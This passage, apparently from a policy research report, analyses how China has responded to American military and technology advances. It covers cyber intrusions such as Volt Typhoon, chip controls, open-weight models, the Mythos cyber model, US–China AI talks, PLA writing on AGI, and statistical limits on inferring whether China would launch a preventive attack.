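Cunningham sees Volt Typhoon as coercion. In January 2025 she told The Wire China that disrupting critical infrastructure is the kind of large-scale effect that China's non-nuclear threats depend on. PLA writings support this view. In 2016 an expert at the Academy of Military Science wrote that deterring an enemy in cyberspace requires long reconnaissance in peacetime and planting backdoors and "logic bombs" (hidden destructive code) in advance. Kania also regards Volt Typhoon as putting into practice ideas that Chinese officers had discussed for years,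 but notes that public reports do not make clear whether Beijing meant to punish, coerce or deter.

Other PLA writings suggest a preference for striking first. A 2013 textbook describes paralyzing an enemy's networks, including important civilian ones, at the same time as physical attacks. Jamestown Foundation's *A Force for Cyber Anarchy or Cyber Order* says that the PLA has consistently favored striking first in information warfare. Such a strike would be operational preemption, as defined earlier, and would most likely come at the start of a war over Taiwan. Nothing in the published sources suggests that China acquired the access in order to halt an American technology program.

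The campaign's secrecy suggests that its main purpose was to prepare for war. A threat works only if the other side knows about it, but the hackers took great care to stay hidden, and Microsoft exposed them. Beijing then waited about a year and a half before hinting at a purpose. China still does not officially acknowledge having any offensive cyber forces, although Jamestown Foundation's *China’s Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* points out that the PLA did so in its 2013 textbook. Most likely, the PLA wanted a wartime option, and officials tried to use it as leverage once the Americans had found the intrusions. Nobody can rule out, however, that China expected the Americans to find some of them and was content to let them worry.

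Such access is dangerous in a crisis whatever its purpose. If American officials discovered it during a confrontation over Taiwan, they could not easily tell spying from preparation for an attack, and they might strike first. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* found that Chinese authors understand that the two look alike but do not discuss how this could start a war. Academic researchers have so far found little connection between cyberattacks and escalation, but they have had no crisis between great powers to study.

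After Snowden's disclosures, China's leaders knew that American hackers were inside Chinese systems and that an American president had ordered preparations for attack. They responded with better defenses, reorganization and more hacking of their own, and there is no sign that they considered using force. This is some evidence that a state can discover such intrusions without resorting to force, but the disclosures came in peacetime, when China's leaders had no particular reason to expect an American attack.

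### Why China has not demonstrated an attack

No publicly known Chinese operation is comparable to Stuxnet or the blackouts in Ukraine. Cunningham finds this puzzling, because a country that wants others to fear an uncertain weapon usually shows that it works. She suspects that China's leaders want to keep such weapons under close control and avoid blowback, but she has no interview or document explaining the decision.

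Michael Horowitz is less puzzled, arguing that destructive cyberattacks are rare for every country and that once an attacker uses its access, the victim will find it and shut it off. The discovery of Chinese hackers deep inside American energy and water systems was also a kind of demonstration of what they could do.

Cyber weapons are also harder to demonstrate than anti-satellite missiles, because the only fully convincing demonstration would be an attack on the United States. China could test its missile on one of its own old satellites, in view of the whole world. It could rehearse a cyberattack on a model of a power grid, but that would not impress anyone who did not see it, and success against another country's grid would prove little about America's.

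China's leaders may also doubt that these attacks would achieve much. Cunningham says that Chinese analysts have studied the disappointing results of Russia's cyberattacks during its invasion of Ukraine to judge whether such weapons work for coercion. Even a successful attack could backfire. ChinaTalk's host compared the idea of cutting off electricity in Texas to Japan's belief in 1941 that Americans would want peace after Pearl Harbor.

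Cunningham and Horowitz agree that uncertainty about an unproven weapon makes the threat more believable, since an attack might fail or might do great harm. But discovering China's access gives the owners of American water plants and power companies a reason to improve their defenses. Horowitz has no doubt that China still has access elsewhere that the Americans have not found.

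## China's response to American AI so far, 2016–2026

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and chain them into an attack with little human help. It could automate work that China's hackers had spent two decades getting good at. Beijing had begun responding to American AI ten years earlier. That response is harder to isolate than its responses to missile defense or GPS, because Chinese companies would have built much of the same technology for commercial reasons whatever the United States did.

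### From AlphaGo to "intelligentized" warfare

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, a board game that the Chinese have long associated with strategy. PLA officers began to discuss whether a machine that could judge a complicated position might also help a commander. The Taiwanese entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment." The Pentagon was meanwhile promoting its "third offset" strategy of using AI and autonomous machines to keep American forces ahead of China's and Russia's.

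In July 2017 the State Council issued a national plan for China to keep pace with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. That October Xi told the party congress to speed up the "intelligentization" of the military, which means using AI throughout military operations, as the PLA had earlier tried to do with information technology.

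AlphaGo was probably not the only cause of the plan, which came 16 months after the match in Seoul. Chinese ministries had published a three-year AI plan in May 2016, which they must have started before the match, and the Obama White House gave them a model when it released its own AI plans that October. As with the 863 program, no foreign war or crisis with Washington came before the 2017 plan. The 2017 plan was also mostly about the economy.

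### The chip controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that this was a month before the release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that made large language models famous. Such models learn from huge amounts of text and need enormous computing power, or "compute." From then on China was responding both to American technology and to an American effort to keep it from catching up.

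The controls exposed a dependence that Washington could exploit, so they came closer than AlphaGo to what Cunningham calls a leverage deficit. But China's effort to make its own chips began before the controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper arguing for tighter controls, notes that Beijing had launched its main chip fund and the Made in China 2025 industrial plan years earlier.

The results so far are poor. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, the chips Huawei makes will have 4 percent of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. That comparison excludes the chips made by Google and Amazon. China lacks the most advanced machines for printing circuits and cannot produce enough high-bandwidth memory. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and so has an interest in this argument, but some of those developers also describe a large gap. In January 2026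 Lin Junyang, who led the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, acknowledged that American laboratories have ten to a hundred times more compute than Chinese ones.

In 2026 the Trump administration began to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but not top-rank chip. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the Chinese had ordered few of them while they tried to build their own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thinks they are "probably many years behind." If Beijing has been discouraging orders, it is making its AI companies wait so that its chipmakers have customers. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company, who evidently wanted the American chips, told an interviewer that the effect of supplying them would be "huge, really huge." He did not think that imports would slow China's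 own chip industry.

### Renting, smuggling and distillation

A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing them, by renting computers in another country. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) warned of this "leakage" through cloud computing, and Washington acted two years later. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes rules of November 16, 2026, that require overseas data centers serving Chinese companies to identify the end users. Exporters also need additional licenses to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

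Smuggling is a separate problem. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, is suspected of diverting advanced chips to China. Public evidence does not show how much of the smuggling Beijing organizes and how much it merely tolerates.

In distillation, a developer copies a stronger model without its code by sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This saves much of the cost of discovering what works. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have done this to American models on a large scale. *Sharper* (2026), a digest from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), summarizes a study that treats it as a Chinese campaign to make up for the shortage of compute. But a developer must have access to a model to distill it, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only a small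 group of partners.

Chinese engineers have also found ways to do more with fewer chips, as Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told a congressional committee in April 2026. Many Chinese models use only a small part of their network for each word. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, also reduced the computation needed for long texts. A model normally compares each word with every earlier one, so a text of 100,000 words requires about 5 billion comparisons. DeepSeek's design compares each word with only the 2,000 most relevant earlier words, which requires about 200 million comparisons, plus a less demanding scan to choose those words. Other Chinese laboratories have adopted this design. American companies can adopt it too, so it lowers the cost of AI without necessarily closing the gap between the two countries.

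### Open-weight models

Chinese developers have let anyone download the weights of many of their best models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a user who has them can run the model on their own computers. Most of the important releases that *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists from 2025 onward are Chinese, including DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

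Releasing open models looks like an asymmetric counter to American companies that sell access to closed ones. It gives foreign developers a reason to build on Chinese technology and lets Beijing present itself as the generous party. It also suits a country with few chips, because users supply the computing power. But the Chinese companies had commercial reasons for releasing their models, and American companies had done the same earlier. The government's support came later and may not last. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reports that in July 2026 officials were discussing such a law and had met Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting access to their models. Anthropic also sees Chinese laboratories starting to keep their best models to themselves.

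### How far behind China is

Because the models are public, outsiders can measure China's lag in AI much better than they could measure its lag in missiles. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's earlier score. By this measure, the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluator METR on the longest tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It also gives an average lag from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of general ability.

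| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General test scores | About 3 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, as Mozilla reports it | Index of general ability | About 4 months on average |

Mozilla estimates that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. This task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so open models would catch up in about eleven months if both trends continued. This forecast is fragile because a single strong American release can restore the gap, as has happened repeatedly.

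These figures only approximate the gap between China and the United States. They leave out Chinese models with closed weights, which may be better, and unreleased American models. Developers can also train models specifically to do well on the tests. The number of chips matters too. If China had a model as good as the best American one but a tenth of the chips, it could run only about a tenth as many copies and would have less compute for developing the next model.

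Even so, a lag of months is very different from the 25 years by which BeiDou trailed GPS.

### AI in the PLA

Less is known about what the PLA has done with these models. Anthropic says the PLA is buying commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles and for offensive cyber operations. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) mentions leaked technical documents that seem to show a state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighboring countries' infrastructure, and possibly for training AI to help with them.

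Such purchases could give the PLA new software in far less time than the eight years it took to write operations regulations after the Gulf War. But a language model does not solve the harder problem of getting the services to fight together, which took the PLA decades. China has announced no strategic guideline centered on AI, although the 2019 adjustment, whose content is unclear, may have moved in that direction.

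### Mythos as seen from Beijing

Mythos Preview made the American lead in AI concrete. Anthropic says the model helped Firefox's developers fix more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. One Chinese security analyst wrote that his side was still sharpening swords while the other had mounted a Gatling gun. Beijing had no access to the model. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) contrasts China's public enthusiasm for open AI models with its private fear of this closed American one.

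The first visible responses came from industry. In June Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and urged China to build its own, according to *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026). Zhou sells security software, so he stands to profit from alarm. *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported three days later that security companies and state universities were developing AI agents and training specialists for both defense and attack.

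*China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (Mallett, 2026) reports that by the end of June China had a new model that rivaled Mythos at finding flaws. That would be remarkably quick, but Mythos stood out because it could also combine flaws into an attack. Anthropic's partners got Mythos in April. Given the general lag of three to four and a half months, open-weight models probably didn't match it until July at the earliest, though a closed Chinese model could have been ahead of them.

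The clearest official reaction came in September, when Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the journal of China's internet regulator. He wrote that "some countries and organizations" could now find flaws quickly and in bulk and carry out complex hacking almost automatically, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. The first of the six dangers he listed was that hostile forces would use AI to spread political rumors and stir up opposition to the party. A day later the regulator published a new version of its AI governance framework, which treats loss of control over AI as a core risk.

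In AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, says that Beijing regards AI as something like electricity, very useful and manageable through regulation. He adds that recent jumps in ability and several alarming incidents have made the risks a higher priority for Beijing.

Beijing has known about American hackers in its networks since Snowden's disclosures. Mythos was a sign that this threat could soon grow much larger. China's published response has been more defensive work and calls for a Chinese equivalent. This is roughly how it responded in 2013 and 2014, but it moved faster this time. China's own offensive operations, including Volt Typhoon, also stand to gain from such a model.

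### Minerals and talks

China's strongest counter to the chip controls has been its control of mineral supplies. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which are used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and it is the main source of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States, a day after Washington tightened the chip controls. In 2025 it also restricted rare earth exports. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes the rare earth restrictions as a response to Trump's tariffs, so they were not a response to American AI in particular. But they gave Beijing leverage over Washington in any technology dispute, and in September 2026 the White House was still trying to get shipments back to "appropriate levels."

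This is much like strategic substitution without the weapons. China found a quick way to do serious harm while staying far short of war. It will become less effective as other countries open mines and refineries, just as Starlink has made China's anti-satellite missiles less effective.

Diplomacy on AI began before Trump's return to office. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection from Tsinghua University, recount the first government talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. Three meetings between Trump and Xi followed in 2026:

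- In Beijing in May the two leaders discussed AI and agreed to start government talks on it.
- In Washington in September they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has made clear what would count as an incident.
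- In Shenzhen on November 19 they agreed, according to Bessent, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

The official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is less specific. It reports that Xi called for cooperation on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, but it mentions no agreement about military operations. The two governments may therefore disagree about what they promised.

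Xi's interest in safeguards also serves China's interests, because China is behind and would lose less than the leader from any slowdown. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he urged safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs. China was also behind when it called for a ban on space weapons in the 1980s. Yet Beijing is wary of where safety talks might lead. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told AFP that China worries "security" could become a tool to restrict its technology. In November the foreign ministry called for new rules on AI and cybersecurity under the United Nations, where Washington has less control (Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026)). Sun's colleague Xiao Qian gives a reason for talks that applies whoever is ahead, which is that a government may mistake a malfunction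 for an attack as AI systems become harder to understand.

The day after the American chip rules of November 16, China's foreign ministry called them economic coercion (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington enforced them (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). Trump arrived in Shenzhen on November 18, and Xi met him at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader. The two sides left their disputes over chips unresolved, according to Ng (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Beijing evidently preferred keeping the trade truce to fighting the new rules immediately.

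### Is Beijing trying to build AGI?

Many American companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. If Beijing believes AGI will decide the balance of power, it should be treating the American lead as an emergency. Whether it believes this is one of the main disputes among people who study Chinese AI.

The skeptics point to the government's spending and plans. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon, and that there is no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The "AI+" action plan of August 2025 sets targets for adoption, 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but none for building the most powerful model. American spending is much larger. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*,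 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026 alone.

Part of the dispute is over the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI," a much less ambitious aim. In October 2025 Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation used Chinese policy documents to argue that AGI had quietly become central to Beijing's strategy. Chan writes in his newsletter, High Capacity, that such documents use the terms for AI and AGI almost interchangeably and promise the same ordinary support for both. Chan's reading seems better, because a government that expected AI to transform society would presumably describe some of the consequences.

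Chinese founders are much more explicit. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said that the company's goal is AGI. A focus on applications can also be a route to AGI. According to *American Affairs*, some Chinese experts doubt that larger language models will ever reach AGI and put their hopes in robots and cars that learn from the physical world. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, describes the city's projects as steps toward general AI. If this is right, Western analysts who look only for giant data centers could miss part of the effort. But robots and smart factories are worth building even if they don't lead to AGI, so they are weak evidence of the government's ultimate aim.

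In *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026), Jacob Stokes considers four interpretations of Chinese policy and concludes that the truth is a messy mixture of all four. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become one. That finding fits the evidence since Mythos better than either extreme. Chen's article shows a senior official worried about very capable American models, but mainly about what they could do to Chinese networks and politics now.

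In an essay on China-US Focus, the Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying describes American executive orders since the first Trump administration as a strategy to lead in AGI. If people around Xi read American policy this way, they may come to see AGI as a state program aimed at China, even if American companies are doing most of the development.

### What PLA officers have written about AGI and war

Skeptics know little about the PLA's views, as Ó hÉigeartaigh has acknowledged. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), published in the PLA's official newspaper on January 21, 2025, is one important exception to the PLA's public silence. It discusses AGI as a possible revolution in war. Rong and Hu both work at the PLA's National Defense University, and Hu Xiaofeng, who has held the rank of major general, designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They spell out the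 Chinese term once and then use the English letters "AGI," so they clearly mean the more ambitious sense of the term.

Rong and Hu think AI will do more than improve existing weapons. They admit that armies once expected too much of cyber warfare, but think AGI is different because it would speed up science itself. They argue that it would make war more likely, because it would favor the attacker and so make striking first the best defense. Better intelligence might prevent some miscalculations, they say, but it might also make leaders overconfident. They also expect armies to overestimate an enemy's AGI, since nobody has experience with it. They close by urging readers to consider how to guard against a surprise attack that uses AGI.

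Their point about striking first describes how AGI could destabilize relations between any two armies. They do not propose attacking American laboratories, and they insist that humans must keep control. But no Chinese source from the earlier cases explains so directly why a new technology might reward the side that attacks first. The article's English translator found no visible follow-up. PLA writers in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as buying and deploying DeepSeek's models. An essay in a military newspaper is also part of a debate, and is weak evidence of what the CMC has decided.

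No public source shows a Chinese leader considering force to stop American AI. For the same reasons as in the earlier cases, this is weak evidence that none has. China has also had little reason to use force so far, because it has been only months behind in a technology that it can partly buy, rent, copy and build for itself, and its leaders do not seem to have believed that the next American model would settle the contest.

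## What the cases share, where they differ, and how much they prove

AI is too recent to count as a finished case, so this section compares the six earlier American leaps. The table measures each delay from the trigger, the event that seems to have moved Beijing to act. For satellites and cyber operations, the trigger came years after the leap.

| American leap | Trigger | First decision | First fielded result | Years to decision; to result | Main response | Sign that China considered force |
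|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space-based missile defense, 1983 | Reagan's speech, March 1983 | 863 program, October 1986 | No known weapon; first astronaut in 2003 | 3.5; 20 | Emulation of research spending | None known |
| Precision strike, 1991 | Gulf War, January 1991 | Strategic guideline, January 1993 | Rules for joint operations, January 1999 | 2; 8 | Mostly emulation | None known |
| Power to intervene over Taiwan, 1995–1999 | Visa for Lee Teng-hui, 1995 | Larger conventional missile force, December 1995 | Anti-ship ballistic missile, about 2010; ordinary missiles sooner | About 0.5; 15 | Asymmetric counter | No preventive attack; missile firings near Taiwan |
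| Homeland missile defense, 1999 | Clinton's plan, January 1999 | Unknown; silo construction began in March 2020 | Several warheads on some older missiles by 2015 | Unknown; at most 16 | Emulation and asymmetric counters | None known |
| Military satellites, 1991 | Belgrade bombing, May 1999 | Anti-satellite weapons, late 2000 to late 2002 | Missile destroyed a satellite in a test, January 2007 | 1.5 to 3.5; 8 | Asymmetric counter, then emulation | None known; a laser illuminated an American satellite around 2005 |
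| Cyber operations, early 1990s | Belgrade bombing, May 1999 | Offensive cyber units, 2000 | Large-scale espionage, 2003 | 1; 4 | Asymmetric counter, then emulation | None known; later access to American infrastructure for use in a war |

### What Beijing usually did

For the five first decisions with known dates, the median wait after the trigger was about two years. Weapons took much longer, often eight years or more. In her talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Fiona Cunningham said that the weapons China chose after its crises began to enter service in the mid-2000s at the earliest, except for missiles, which came a little sooner. Cyber espionage, which required no manufacturing, was the quickest result. The delays are longer when counted from the American leap instead of the trigger. China decided to build anti-satellite weapons about ten years after the Gulf War, and one of them first hit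 a satellite 16 years after the war.

China was studying the American military closely all that time. Cunningham told ChinaTalk that Chinese journals she picked up in a university library had many articles on autonomous weapons and military AI, with English footnotes to the work of Michael Horowitz, who co-hosted the interview. Horowitz recalled a Chinese conference participant telling him, "We read all of your things." Most Chinese analysts learned English at school, and the American military publishes a great deal, so it is easy to follow. But close study is a poor guide to when China will act. A PLA journal was covering American computer viruses by 1992, eight years before Jiang Zemin approved offensive cyber units.

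China also chose its investments carefully when it had little money. Cunningham found that the nuclear scientist Zhu Guangya and General Zhang Wannian both told the PLA and the arms industry not to copy foreign militaries without adapting the lessons to China. China has since become less selective. Horowitz describes the last decade of its military modernization as "everything everywhere all at once," which suggests that its earlier restraint came more from poverty than from doctrine.

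The common claim that China answers with asymmetric counters is about half right. Such counters dominated its early response over Taiwan, in space and in cyberspace, but in the last two China later moved toward emulation. Its response to the Gulf War was mostly emulation from the start. China seems to have used asymmetric counters while it was too poor or too far behind to build what the United States had, which is also the logic of strategic substitution.

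China used diplomacy mainly when the United States had announced a weapon but not yet built it, or when a treaty might still keep weapons out of a new area. It campaigned against Reagan's missile shield, Clinton's interceptors, Golden Dome and weapons in space. It does not seem to have run a similar campaign against precision bombing, which was already in use by 1991 and would have been very hard to ban.

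### Announcements, wars and crises

An announced leap was harder for Beijing to assess than a demonstrated one. Chinese experts argued for almost three years after Reagan's speech, partly because nobody knew what the United States would build. After the Gulf War, the CMC ordered a study within days, and the officers soon agreed on what they had seen.

Fravel explains this by arguing that new technology alone leads only the most advanced states to change their military strategy, because they have the money and industry to work out its uses. A poorer state does better to wait and see what works in someone else's war. This argument fits China in the 1980s and 1990s well, but it fits much less well now that China is one of the most advanced military powers. Beijing therefore might not wait for a war again before it reacts to a new American technology.

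Crises seem to have sped up China's decisions. China decided on conventional missiles about half a year after Lee's visa and on cyber units about a year after the Belgrade bombing, compared with two years for its decision after the Gulf War and three and a half for the one after Reagan's speech. Crises also changed who started the process. After Belgrade, Jiang ordered the search for new weapons himself, while the 863 program began with four scientists.

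But crises may speed up decisions less than these cases suggest. The leadership approved a program seven months after the scientists' letter reached Deng Xiaoping in March 1986, though no crisis was under way. The anti-satellite decision may have taken more than three years despite the anger over the Belgrade embassy bombing. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of a crisis from those of money, available technology and access to the top leader.

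Homeland missile defense fits neither pattern. No single war or crisis prompted the silo fields, and work on them began 21 years after Clinton's announcement. Yet they are the largest thing China has built in any of the six cases. So a muted first reaction, such as Beijing's mild statement when Washington left the ABM Treaty in 2002, is a poor guide to what China will eventually do.

### Why China did not attack

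There is no sign in any of the cases that China considered a preventive attack to stop an American program. In *Explaining China's Escalation over the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands* (2016), Fravel asks why China had never used armed force against Japan over the islands, which both countries claim. He finds such non-events difficult to explain and calls them "overdetermined," meaning that several explanations fit them at once. At least five explanations fit China's restraint toward American technology.

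The simplest explanation is that China was too weak. It had no conventional weapon that could have seriously damaged laboratories or factories in the continental United States. But weakness did not stop China from sending troops against American forces in Korea in 1950, when the United States had nuclear weapons and China had none. *Striking First: A History of Thankfully Lost Opportunities* (Betts 2003) cites a count of only three preemptive wars in the past century, including China's entry into Korea. China's leaders feared that the Americans would attack China next, though Betts thinks it almost certain that they would not have.

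If weakness were the main reason for restraint, China should also have become readier to use its forces as they improved. In the South China Sea it mostly has not. Ketian Zhang (2019) finds that Beijing used military coercion there in the 1990s, avoided coercion from 2000 to 2006, and has relied largely on nonmilitary pressure since 2007, although its forces are far stronger. These cases involve China's neighbors, not the United States, so they are only indirect evidence. Starlink, an American system, is more direct evidence. When SpaceX launched its first 60 satellites in 2019, China was no longer held back by weakness in the narrow sense, since it had already tested a missile that could reach low orbit, but it did not attack them.

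American nuclear weapons are a better explanation, but the record can't test it, because the United States had them in every case. India's early nuclear program would be a useful comparison, since China already had a bomb and India could not retaliate with one. Korea shows that an American nuclear arsenal doesn't automatically deter China, but in 1950 China's leaders thought a hostile army was approaching their border, which is a much stronger reason to run such a risk than research on a missile shield.

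Another possibility is that none of the leaps was decisive. The United States never built Reagan's shield, and its later homeland defense stayed small. Precision bombing and satellites made the American military much stronger in a conventional war, but they did not take away China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If so, the record covers only leaps that China could tolerate and gives no guidance about how it would respond to a decisive one. This is the most important explanation for a forecaster, but there is no case to test it against.

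China also had time, since its analysts expected to have 20 to 30 years to answer Reagan's shield. When delay looks harmful, Beijing can act much faster than it did after any American leap. On September 7, 2010, Japan detained a Chinese fishing captain near the Senkaku Islands and began to prosecute him under Japanese law, which Beijing saw as a new way of asserting Japan's claim. Within 17 days China had suspended talks on natural gas, frozen high-level exchanges and arrested four Japanese citizens, and Japan had released the captain. After the Japanese government bought three of the islands in September 2012, Beijing began regular patrols inside their territorial waters, where its government ships had gone only four times before. It did not use armed force either time. China's slow responses to American technology therefore reflect the nature of the problem rather than an inability to move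 quickly.

The last explanation is that Beijing prefers not to start wars, as its official statements insist. China's wars since 1949 arose from territorial and political disputes, not from a rival's new technology. But China has no general rule against striking early. In *Power Shifts and Escalation*, Fravel (2008) counts 23 territorial disputes between China and its neighbors, and finds that China used force in six. Most of these uses of force followed a decline in China's bargaining power, which gave its leaders a preventive motive to fight before their position got worse. Fravel also notes that China offered concessions in 17 of the disputes, so it was not eager to fight, but its leaders have been willing to use force to stop a decline when the issue was land.

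This behavior is also common elsewhere, so explaining it doesn't require a special Chinese preference. A Military Strategy Magazine article on preventive war observes that most states that expect a rival to become stronger buy weapons, conscript soldiers and invest in better technology. The article is about declining powers that fear a rising one. China was the rising power, and its economy grew quickly for decades, so it had even more reason to wait.

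Nuclear deterrence, the lack of a decisive leap and the time China had to respond are together enough to explain the record. China's weakness probably mattered most in the earlier cases. It may also have a settled preference, but the record can be explained without one.

Chinese archives could distinguish between these explanations, as American archives have for the plans to attack China's nuclear program. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the Pentagon that a strike was feasible, so inability doesn't explain why Kennedy and Johnson held back. A Chinese document would be evidence of weakness if it rejected an attack as impossible, of deterrence if it warned of retaliation, and of a belief that China had time to respond if it forecast that countermeasures would be ready soon enough. If a fully open archive contained no discussion of an attack, a settled preference against attacking would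 become more plausible, though the leaders might also have seen no threat serious enough to justify one.

Without such files, the best evidence would come from a case that differed in one important way, such as a leap that threatened China's ability to retaliate, a leap that left only months to respond, or a new weapon in a country with no nuclear protector. Restraint in any of these cases would be stronger evidence about Beijing's preferences than restraint after another American advance that it has decades to answer.

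### What six quiet cases can prove

Two standard formulas show how little six cases can establish, even on generous assumptions. The first, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. If it has happened s times in n cases, the estimated chance of it happening in the next case is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no attacks in six cases, the estimate is (0 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 1/8, or 12.5 percent.

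The rule starts by assuming that every possible rate of attack, from never to always, is equally likely. If the true rate is p, the chance of six cases without an attack is (1 − p)^6. The rule weights each possible rate by that chance and takes the average, which is 1/8. A rate of 90 percent gets almost no weight, because it would produce six cases without an attack only once in a million tries. A rate of 10 percent gets much more weight, because it would produce them more than half the time.

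The other formula gives the highest attack rate that the record doesn't rule out. The usual standard rules out any rate that would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^6 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39 percent. If China attacked in 39 percent of cases like these, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance of seeing six in a row without an attack, so the record can't exclude that rate, though this doesn't make it likely.

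Both formulas assume that the cases are independent and that the chance of attack is the same in each, but neither assumption holds here. Jiang Zemin led the party during at least part of the response in five of the six cases. The Belgrade bombing prompted both the space and cyber decisions, and the Gulf War first displayed both American satellites and precision strike. If Jiang was unusually cautious, or if American power in the 1990s made any attack unthinkable, the same cause prevented an attack in several cases. The six cases might then provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

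| Independent cases without an attack | Laplace estimate for the next case | 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 percent | 95 percent |
| 3 | 20 percent | 63 percent |
| 6 | 12.5 percent | 39 percent |
| 59 | 1.6 percent | Just under 5 percent |

It would therefore take 59 independent cases to push the upper bound below 5 percent, and American military leaps are far too rare to provide that many. Counting stealth aircraft or armed drones separately would lengthen the list, but it would mostly count the same leaders and circumstances again.

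The differences between the cases are a more serious problem than their small number. A missile shield that existed only on paper and a fleet of working satellites posed different threats, and attacking them would have carried different risks. A leap that threatened to give the United States a decisive advantage would be different again, so the past cases provide very little evidence about how China would respond to it.

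The estimate also depends on Laplace's starting assumption that a preventive attack is as likely as not, which few historians would share. If one instead starts with a chance of 1 in 20 and gives that belief as much weight as 20 observed cases, the starting belief determines nearly all of the result, because six cases without an attack lower the chance only to 1 in 26, or from 5 to just under 4 percent.

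Scholars disagree about what that belief should be. Betts writes that preemptive wars are extremely rare but that preventive wars are common, judging by the reasons attackers give. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the U.S. Defense Department, argues that people forget many examples of both because they don't want to excuse dictators or admit that democracies have planned to start wars. Fravel's figures for territorial disputes would suggest a rate of 6 in 23, or about 26 percent. That would be a poor estimate for technology, since most of those disputes lasted for decades and involved weaker opponents, but it shows how much the estimate depends on which cases are used for comparison. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask which conditions make a preventive attack more likely, rather than simply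 counting cases.

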